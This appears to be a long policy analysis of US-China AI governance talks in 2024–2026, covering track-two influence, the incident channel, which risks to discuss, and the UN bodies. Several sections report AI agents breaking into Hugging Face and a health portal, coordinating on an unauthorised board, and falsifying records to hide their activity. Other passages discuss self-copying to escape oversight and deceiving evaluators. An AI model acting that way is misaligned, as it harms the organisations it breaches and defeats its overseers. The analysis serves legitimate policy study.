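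The black boxes did not produce a treaty, however. The two governments continued to disagree about the number of inspections. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory, but they did not ban underground tests. Gardels credits Pugwash with influencing that treaty, but the black-box episode shows only that Pugwash influenced the negotiations.

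The role of unofficial talks in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is disputed. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would feed the arms race, because the other side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this reasoning in 1967, when the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him in person. The Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives contacts between scientists a large part of the credit. But McNamara had made the same argument officially, the Soviet defensive system was expensive and worked poorly, and the United States had begun to build its own. The scientists' influence is hard to separate from these other pressures.

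### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Official talks on AI came out of a meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team in Geneva, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed discussion of extreme risks, but the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also call the meeting a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces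 New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about restrictions on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from July 2026, argues instead that the Geneva talks badly lacked technical expertise because generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council ran them. The disagreement may be partly about what "technical" means. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, which is very different from testing models. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese side included the science ministry and the internet regulator as well as diplomats. The accounts agree that the two teams arrived to discuss different things, and that was probably enough to make the meeting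 fail.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office. One man remembers advising the incoming team to continue the talks but finding little interest, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

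### The talks resume, 2026

That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Officials told the newspaper that both governments were alarmed, and that there were quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump went to Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that they were difficult "when we are competing with each other".

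Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, AI Safety in China reported, but they took about four months to begin. Before they began, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy. He thought a first meeting might at most settle the meaning of some basic terms, such as "frontier model".

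On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, mainly to discuss trade. The official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent spent part of that weekend on the incident channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials then announced the plan before the presidents had met.

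Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September without a joint text on AI. Each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas. It records a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House list has the same two items but calls the first a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Washington said that both sides had agreed to the new term. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

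Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. Trump added to the doubt the next day by saying he was "not looking to open it up", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he meant information about American models, officials may not be allowed to say much about what went wrong with one.

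On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue more fully. He said it should prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which hosts a track-two dialogue on the digital economy. His speech shows that the committee can get a cabinet member to address it, but not that he took the idea from the committee.

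### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

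Xinhua's account is much less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as reporting that Xi told Trump their countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary contains no limits on military systems. Beijing could therefore honour Xi's statement by regulating chatbots, without accepting the restrictions on its army that Bessent's version would impose.

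Bessent's wording is also loose, since he mentioned "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". Choosing where a drone patrols is a military decision, but few people would call the patrol a major action. Centrum.cz raises a similar question, whether a commander may approve a whole operation or must confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the safest conclusion is that the presidents discussed human control and that Washington described the result more boldly.

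Trump also said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). No public account of a separate November session of the new dialogue has emerged. As of early December, the two presidents had not yet held their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expected them to address tariff cuts and the trade truce.

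### Did scholars prepare the nuclear statement?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has the strongest case for having influenced the Lima statement, since its members had agreed on nearly the same principle seven months earlier. Its organisers also sent summaries to both governments, so officials could plausibly have got the idea from the summaries.

However, the American half of the idea was already official policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. The US government therefore did not need scholars to suggest what to ask for. If the dialogue made a difference, it did so by helping the Chinese government to agree.

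Beijing had other reasons to agree. It gave up little by making the promise, since no nuclear power is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, and the promise gave Xi a result from his last meeting with Biden. The official talks in Geneva may also have led to the promise. AI Safety in China credits them with producing the statement, and MacCarthy and Schonander say that they focused on military uses of AI, so the subject could have reached Chinese officials there. That is hard to reconcile with Singer's description of a failed conversation about extreme risks, but the talks could have gone badly and still produced one usable idea.

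The dialogue showed American officials that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle, and it gave those experts several years to explain it at home. A dated Chinese document that cited the dialogue, or an interview with someone who drafted Xi's position, would make the case for its influence much stronger. Without either, it is reasonable to conclude that the dialogue probably helped, but not that it was the cause.

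A later proposal was less successful. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of CISS suggested extending the nuclear principle to other nuclear powers, including Russia. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had an ideal occasion to do this in Shenzhen, where they signed a joint declaration on the day of the bilateral meeting. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. Sun's institute has as good a route to Chinese officials as any in the field, so access alone is not enough to get a proposal adopted.

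### Did scholars prepare the incident channel?

The incident channel looks at first like a clearer success. Kyle Chan's proposal for emergency channels, which built on Colin Kahl's remarks to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, appeared eight months before the two governments agreed on one. Two scholars in China also called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, Xiao Qian on 12 May and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University two days later, according to AI Safety in China.

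Xiao's and Cai's articles came too late to be the origin of the idea, because American officials were already exploring a channel before Trump's trip. The officials described their aim as "reviving" talks on a channel, which suggests that some officials had discussed one earlier, possibly before Chan wrote. Kahl's remarks and Chan's essay are therefore the earliest unofficial versions on record, but neither can be shown to predate the officials' own idea.

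The known route from unofficial talks into government is also discouraging, because the proposal that Olcott and colleagues traced to the Trump administration seemed to gain no support there. Bessent worked on the channel himself, so evidence that ideas from unofficial talks reached it would probably have to come from his Treasury staff. Nobody has said publicly which papers those staff read or which scholars they met.

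The official text shares only the proposals' general idea. Chan's channels were meant to identify an attacker before either country retaliated, but the only purpose given in the September lists is communication about incidents. Governments have set up crisis lines since Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, and a senior American official told reporters in May that the White House wanted for AI what it already had in many other areas.

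Alarm over Mythos explains the channel's timing much better than the scholars' essays do. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave both governments another reason to want a channel before September. The evidence so far that unofficial talks produced the channel is weak. The talks may still have made it easier to accept, since officials who looked for advice would have found American and Chinese experts already in favour.

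This conclusion could change if the two governments publish procedures for the channel that give it the purpose Chan had in mind, because the channel would then match his proposal far more specifically.

It is just as hard to tell whether unofficial talks led to Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices. Singer recommended in May that the official talks start with how to test models, and his Carnegie programme took part in the informal talks in September. But Bessent had already spoken of "best practices" for AI in May, and in June Trump signed an executive order creating a government process to evaluate advanced models. By November, Bessent could have taken the idea from his own administration.

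### Who could receive an idea

A scholar with a good proposal still needs to find an official who can use it. The Asia Society argues that neither government has a suitable office, because the people who know how to test frontier models work outside the agencies that have power. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap".

The American body with the most expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Leading developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements, but it cannot stop a release. Its political position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

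Other American agencies each have some of the relevant expertise. The National Security Agency understands hacking, and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in secret since April 2024. The June executive order brought some of this work together by asking developers for access to their models for up to 30 days before release, but the scheme is voluntary and deals mainly with cyberattacks. Bessent leads the talks with China because they grew out of the trade negotiations, and his small staff has little background in AI.

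In Beijing, the internet regulator controls the registration of public-facing models, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the security ministries handle hacking. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but has too little rank, money and technical skill to direct the others. In September 2025 a national standards committee published a risk framework that covers loss of control, giving Chinese agencies a common document on the subject. But the Asia Society finds that no agency has both the skill to apply the framework to frontier models and the power to act on the results.

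This arrangement has one advantage for track two, which is that the foreign ministry lacks its own specialists and relies heavily on outside institutes. One of these is the institute that Xue Lan leads at Tsinghua, whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. An idea from an unofficial meeting may therefore reach a Chinese diplomat's speaking notes quite easily, but it will less easily reach a regulator who can order a company to change a model. Diplomats are enough for a statement of principle like the one in Lima, but an incident channel also needs regulators.

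Suppose that an autonomous agent from a Chinese company breaks into an American hospital's network. On the American side, the cybersecurity agency would see the attack, CAISI might recognise the model's behaviour, and the Treasury negotiated the channel. On the Chinese side, a diplomat may answer, but the company holds the records, and the police or the internet regulator would have to demand them. Before such a case arises, scholars could work out which offices must speak to each other and what the first message should contain, and they could introduce the specialists to each other. The Asia Society observes that American officials, including those at CAISI, have so far had little serious contact with China's AI safety community.

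The gap is only part of the explanation. The presidents agreed on the channel although neither government had an obvious agency to run it, so leaders can act without one when they want an announcement. Even having an agency clearly in charge may not be enough to finish the details. The two armed forces have long-established offices for crisis communication. In September the governments promised to conclude a memorandum on the subject as soon as possible, and the offices met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. By early December the two sides were still working on the memorandum, and officials within the US administration disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

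## Which risks the two sides can usefully discuss

A good subject for the two countries to discuss is serious enough to justify the effort, worries both of them, and can be discussed without giving away an advantage. Few subjects meet all three conditions. Both governments want to protect children from harmful chatbots and can talk about this freely, but such chatbots are not an extreme risk. A fault in an AI system that helps detect incoming missiles could kill millions, but neither military will explain how its system works.

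People also have to recognise a risk before they can discuss it. Qi Haotian (祁, 2025), in *超越二元论*, sorts AI relations between countries by how large a risk is and how easily it can be identified. He argues that technical faults are usually easier to identify than the slow, indirect effects of complex interactions. Actors who rate the same risk differently will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate on it.

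The condition about advantage is hard to judge because delegates come to learn as well as to explain. Former American officials value AI safety talks partly for what they reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese delegates presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so each side has a reason to say less than it knows.

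### A poll of thirteen people

In the poll where former American officials were less hopeful about talks than people active in track two, Kimmel also asked respondents to rate 12 topics. The seven officials and six track-two or AI safety participants scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that a dialogue between governments could make meaningful progress) and on value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

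Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable, though the track-two group considered them more urgent. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which runs on computers in both countries.

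Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that present or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The first three overlap so much that they may be one popular idea counted three times. Fixing open-source software is missing from the four, although the former officials thought it feasible. Respondents may have considered it less important, or the track-two group may have been less hopeful about it.

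With so few people, one opinion can change a result. If one of the seven officials had scored a topic two points lower, the group's average would have fallen by almost 0.3 on a four-point-wide scale. Kimmel reports that the officials' two favourites barely passed 50 per cent, so their lead over the other ten is fragile. Another diplomat with different contacts might have got a different ranking.

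The poll is mainly useful as a record of how 13 informed people think. It shows that former negotiators who expect little from Beijing and safety specialists who expect more could still agree on some priorities. It cannot show what Beijing would accept, because all the former officials were American.

### Two other ways to choose topics

Some of Kimmel's topics came from an earlier paper, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), in which Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for common ground in documents from both countries. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American texts, including government policies, company white papers and reports on new models. They read the texts in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

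Overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about how a system works. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, and weak on privacy. The two countries also agreed strongly that AI could be used to improve safety, but only moderately on testing models and on outside audits. The strongest agreement therefore concerned ordinary product quality, which is far from the gravest danger. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that dialogue would not necessarily be most valuable in the areas of common ground.

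Their results are also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order on AI that Trump has since rescinded. In 2024 they found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control. China's national standards committee has since listed self-improvement, deception of evaluators and escape from test environments as dangers in the third version of its safety framework, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The framework is guidance rather than law, but the two sides would now start a dialogue on those dangers with more common ground than the 2024 documents suggest.

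Guest and Williams, who put secrecy first, settled on seven themes:

- how developers manage risk;
- national regulation;
- international rules and institutions;
- ways to stop dangerous systems from spreading to other countries;
- how an accident or misuse might come about;
- technical methods of making models safer;
- tests of model safety.

Their main warning is that delegates can reveal a capability without describing it. If American scientists suddenly insist on discussing biological weapons, their Chinese counterparts may infer that a new American model has become better at biology. News that a company has begun testing for a particular danger, or has sharply tightened its security, can lead to similar inferences. If the inference is wrong, the listeners' country may race to match a capability that does not exist.

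### Biological misuse by non-state actors

This subject fits the three conditions best, because a terrorist's pathogen could kill people in both countries without either government being at fault. The two countries can also compare methods for measuring how much today's models would help a terrorist make one.

The two sides could begin by discussing what a test should measure. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. The Biden order called for assessing how much more a model helped a weapon-maker than the internet already did. A model might pass the Chinese test by refusing to mention a banned substance, but fail the American one by solving a laboratory problem without naming the substance. Scientists could explain this difference to each other without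 revealing any biology.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory gives its model 100 dangerous requests and the model refuses 90. The laboratory's scientists could tell their American counterparts the refusal rate, who wrote the requests, how they graded partial answers, and what they did after the ten failures. The rate would be useful because there is evidence that at least one Chinese model refuses such requests less reliably than American ones. The two sides could also compare rules for screening DNA orders.

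They should withhold the ten requests that worked and, above all, the answers. Even a list of the laboratory steps the model solved could help someone who was stuck on one of them. Guest and Williams also object that a detailed account of a good test can serve as instructions for building a more dangerous model, because testers often use careful prompting or extra training to bring out an offensive ability and so find out whether the model has it.

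### Warning of AI incidents

The governments have agreed to a channel for AI incidents but have not publicly defined "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covered a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* would set different limits on what the channel covers. Paul Triolo suggested that it would probably be used if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to a website in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and wanted leaders to hear quickly about anything that affected the command of nuclear weapons.

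VOA reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have unless the breach had done serious damage. With a low threshold, officials could receive so many messages that they stop reading them carefully, but with a high one, they wouldn't warn each other until people had been hurt. One solution would be to send technical staff a routine notice of every cross-border intrusion and reserve urgent calls for serious harm.

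A first warning needs to include little secret information. The sender could say when the activity began, which systems it reached, whether it was still going on, and how the other country could recognise and block it. It could leave out the model's design, its full records and the methods used to detect the activity. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

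Information about software flaws is harder to share. Xiao would include notices of AI vulnerabilities in the communication arrangements. If an American model discovers a flaw in a program used by Chinese hospitals, warning China before a fix is ready could help Chinese defenders, but it would also give Chinese intelligence a way into American hospitals that use the same program. It is safer to give the program's maintainers time to fix the flaw, then alert both countries when the fix is released. This may be why Kimmel says the topic could benefit from a statement of principles but requires close cooperation.

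A good definition does not guarantee that the other side will answer a call. According to Kimmel, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line during the 2023 balloon incident, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. A channel run by technical staff might be more likely to keep working during such a dispute than one between ministers, particularly if the staff already exchange routine notices.

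### Loss of control

Loss of control is as grave as any risk on the list, and officials in both countries now discuss it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Scott Bessent expected future talks to cover protocols for autonomous agents that nobody can control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) adds that some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article did not call for slower development.

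Delegates have difficulty discussing loss of control because the best evidence comes from companies' newest, unreleased models. A scientist who describes how such a model deceived its testers also reveals that the company has a model capable of deceiving them.

Guest and Williams offer a partial solution. They distinguish offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to make a weapon, from evasive ones, which help a misaligned system escape human oversight, for example by copying itself to an outside server. A country has good reason to hide how it brings out an offensive capability, but it would gain little if its rival's models escaped their own developers. The two sides could therefore share more about how they test for evasive capabilities than about how they test for offensive ones.

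Some tests would fall into both categories. Methods for measuring how well an agent works alone may also help people build better agents, and an agent that can copy itself to another server may also be useful in an attack. Delegates could agree beforehand to use published tests and older models, which would reveal less about the newest systems.

Some research on prevention is also safer to share because it does little to make a model more capable. Guest and Williams suggest methods that stop systems from seeking excessive influence, detect unusual behaviour, or keep AI systems safe when they interact. The work on interacting systems looks especially relevant now that 1,200 of OpenAI's agents have exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, which happened after Guest and Williams wrote. China and the United States would both need such methods if an American agent began dealing with a Chinese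 one.

### Three agendas for the official dialogue

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander proposed a modest programme in which technical experts from key agencies would meet regularly to compare ways of assessing and reducing three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. The two countries would not trade concessions, but each might adopt a good idea because it served its own interests. MacCarthy and Schonander think Biden and Xi did this when both endorsed human control over nuclear weapons.

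They leave out the most contentious subjects. Almost all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would see pressure to close them as a disguised attempt to hold its companies back. The two sides could still discuss how to make open models harder to misuse. Giving Chinese institutions access to Anthropic's Mythos might help them repair their software, but Triolo called the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States. Anthropic shared the model with 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

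Two months later the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argued for putting loss of control first. The Center believes that safety research needs time to catch up and that the two governments should discuss how to slow, or "pace", the development of the most advanced AI. It proposed that American officials open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. The briefing would reveal relatively little new information, since METR had already published an account.

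The Center wanted five results from the September talks:

- an emergency line;
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase it took from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster, CCTV;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
- a statement by the two presidents about loss of control.

Of the five, only the emergency line came out of that month's summit.

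Xiao's proposal, published by Tsinghua on 3 September, is broader than either. She borrows three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. She expects the earliest progress on misuse, for example through voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI cyber operations and agreed categories of protected infrastructure. For malfunctions, a technical group would compare tests, incident reports and rules for releasing models. Systemic risks include unemployment and harm to children, which she thinks may be the least sensitive area in which to show goodwill.

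| | MacCarthy and Schonander | Center for American Progress | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Narrow technical risks | Loss of control | Misuse by non-state actors |
| Main activity | Regular exchange of methods | Talks on whether and how to slow development | Practical steps in three categories |
| Attitude to restraint | No reciprocal commitments | Explore mutual pacing | Voluntary limits on some cyber operations |
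| Disputes over chips | Handle elsewhere | Keep from taking over the talks | Avoid new restrictions just before a meeting |

The disagreement about which subjects to discuss is smaller than it first appears. MacCarthy and Schonander would let experts discuss alignment and ways to keep models inside safe environments, both of which concern loss of control. Xiao's second category covers many of the same subjects. An American briefing on Hugging Face could fit any of the three agendas.

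The two sides differ over the pace of AI development. A government that slows its developers alone may hand the lead to its rival, so a slowdown normally depends on both acting together. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out promises to slow down on the condition that the other side does too. On 8 September, Bessent gave the same reason for rejecting a pause, saying that the Chinese would not pause. Kimmel doubts that Beijing would accept limits while it is behind, pointing out that China seems to be building towards nuclear parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position.

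The Center replies that Beijing has selfish reasons to listen, because chaos caused by a runaway AI could threaten the Party's rule, and the most likely source may be an American company in a hurry. This is a good reason for Beijing to want to know what American companies are doing, but it does not show that China would slow its own. The narrow agenda has a better chance of producing regular meetings, but it could leave the two countries with excellent testing methods and no agreement about what to do when a model fails. A sensible compromise would be to ask experts what evidence should justify a slowdown, without asking either government to promise one yet.

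The Center's plan for open research has a different weakness. The Center claims that publishing better control techniques would help everyone because they give no country a lasting advantage. Guest and Williams point out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control but also more useful, including for offensive purposes. Governments would need to decide case by case which techniques to publish. Methods that mainly detect unusual behaviour would be a safer place to start.

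### Liu Chong's graded responses

In September 2026, Liu Chong of CICIR, the institute associated with China's security ministry, suggested that the two countries agree on shared terms and scale their responses to the level of danger, rather than set fixed red lines.

Small problems are attractive to discuss because a government can admit to one without admitting that a forbidden system exists. The signatories at Oxford wanted operators to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. A company facing that penalty has a strong reason to deny that its system crossed the line. If a minor escape led only to a pause and a report, the company might disclose it sooner.

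Other experts would combine the two methods. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, wants mutually recognised red lines for national security but also supports Sisson's idea of a hierarchy of risks. A commentary in China-US Focus suggests that a joint track 1.5 committee maintain and update a list of warning signs, such as dangerous autonomy and attempts to gain power. Officials could use the list to decide how serious an incident was.

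The Hugging Face attack makes a good test. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company and the two governments had already adopted the following scale. The levels are illustrative and do not come from Liu.

| Level | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent breaks the rules of a test but stays inside it | The developer investigates |
| 2 | An agent leaves the test environment | The developer stops the test and tells its government |
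| 3 | An agent enters a foreign organisation's computers | The governments warn each other and exchange technical details |
| 4 | An agent threatens vital services or nobody can stop it | Leaders speak and the developer shuts down every copy |

The agents' unauthorised message board would have been a level 1 event. OpenAI might have prevented the break-in if it had noticed and investigated the board in time. The break-in would have reached level 3, but Washington could not have sent a prompt warning, because OpenAI was slow to identify its own agents.

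The scale would still have let Chinese officials report a level 3 intrusion by an unknown agent and ask American officials to check their companies, without accusing the United States of an attack. A rule that required a message only from the country responsible would have failed, because neither government knew which country that was. The victim's government must therefore be able to start the process. According to VOA, the agents reportedly tried to hide their activity by falsifying records, so the initial grade would have to be provisional.

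Shared terms would also have mattered, because whether the attack counts as loss of control depends on which of the two Brookings–Tsinghua definitions is used. OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them, so an American official might say that the company had lost control only temporarily, or not at all. The attack would count under Li Qiang's definition, because the agents did not operate according to human objectives. Unless the two governments agreed on the term, they could agree on all the facts and still grade the attack differently.

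Grading incidents has two drawbacks. A government can play down an incident to avoid the stronger response, just as a company can deny crossing a red line. A graded response also begins only after something has gone wrong, whereas the red lines were meant to prevent developers from building the most dangerous systems. Liu's approach suits incidents that people can survive and learn from. The scale would still need a fixed limit at the top for dangers that might allow no second chance, such as a system that can evade every attempt to stop it.

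### Why "chips for safety" was rejected

Under a "chips for safety" bargain, the United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. The idea has obvious appeal in Beijing, whose delegates came to the 2024 Geneva talks hoping for relief from the controls. Singer says the bargain was rejected that year and should be rejected again in 2026, though he does not explain why at length.

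MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to adopt safety measures for its own protection, whatever the other does. If Washington offered chips in exchange for those measures, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next one until it received a better offer, and trade negotiators would soon be directing the experts' work.

The exchange would also be uneven, and it could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. Washington could not take the chips back once they had arrived, and Chinese developers could use them to train more powerful models. A promise to test those models would be harder to check than the delivery of chips, and easier to abandon.

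Supporters of a bargain can answer that China needs some reward for cooperating with a country that restricts its industry. The narrow agenda offers one, since Chinese hospitals and banks would benefit from warnings and better tests, but China would gain more from unrestricted chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official who favours tighter chip controls, argues that the controls do not rule out cooperation on safety. This is harder to believe in Beijing than in Washington, because new controls can look like proof of bad faith there.

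Xiao makes a much smaller request, that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington could agree to this without selling China more chips, and could still impose restrictions afterwards. It already allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Disputes about which chips to sell can stay in that licensing process while the safety experts meet.

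## Whether the UN or direct talks should come first

The agendas for the official dialogue leave out the UN's other 191 members. At the UNIDIR conference in Geneva, delegates repeatedly told R. David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue that the American–Chinese conversation should be part of a global one. He told Brookings he expects the two-country conversation to stay at the forefront, because the United States and China have the most to gain and lose and because the world needs rules quickly.

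People who would start with direct talks point out that American and Chinese companies make most frontier models. Washington might be able to stop a training run in Texas, but the General Assembly could not. Two governments can also move faster than 193. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel four months after announcing a dialogue, while the General Assembly needed 11 months to turn the promise of a scientific panel into terms of reference.

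Others think such a settlement would be neither fair nor lasting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI demands governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself". A deal between the United States and China would probably protect their own hospitals and banks first, and a new US president could drop it, as Trump dropped the Geneva channel in 2025.

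### American objections to the UN bodies

The General Assembly held a recorded vote on the UN Panel's members on 12 February 2026 because the American representative asked for one. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did China and Russia.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone the technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the Panel's selection had not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member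 scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The complaint about authority is hard to reconcile with the Panel's terms, which forbid it to prescribe policy. The complaint about selection is stronger. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, but the published criteria do not explain why these 40 were chosen over more than 2,500 others, and governments voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine abstained because of a single Russian nominee, whom it accused of close links to state institutions.

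The US administration took part in what followed. In July it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to a Global Dialogue that more than 60 ministers attended. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Brookings. Two Americans also serve on the Panel in a personal capacity.

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). In the same sentence he rejected "anything to control or stifle" AI, which would include a cap on training negotiated with Beijing as well as UN rules. He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and he discussed human control of AI with Xi the same day. His statements are compatible with warnings and comparisons of tests, which is about as far as the two governments have gone.

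### China's support for the UN, and its own organisation

China voted for the Panel's members and asked them to make capacity-building a "core issue". Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and oversee AI. In June 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the ministry had announced the dialogue with the United States.

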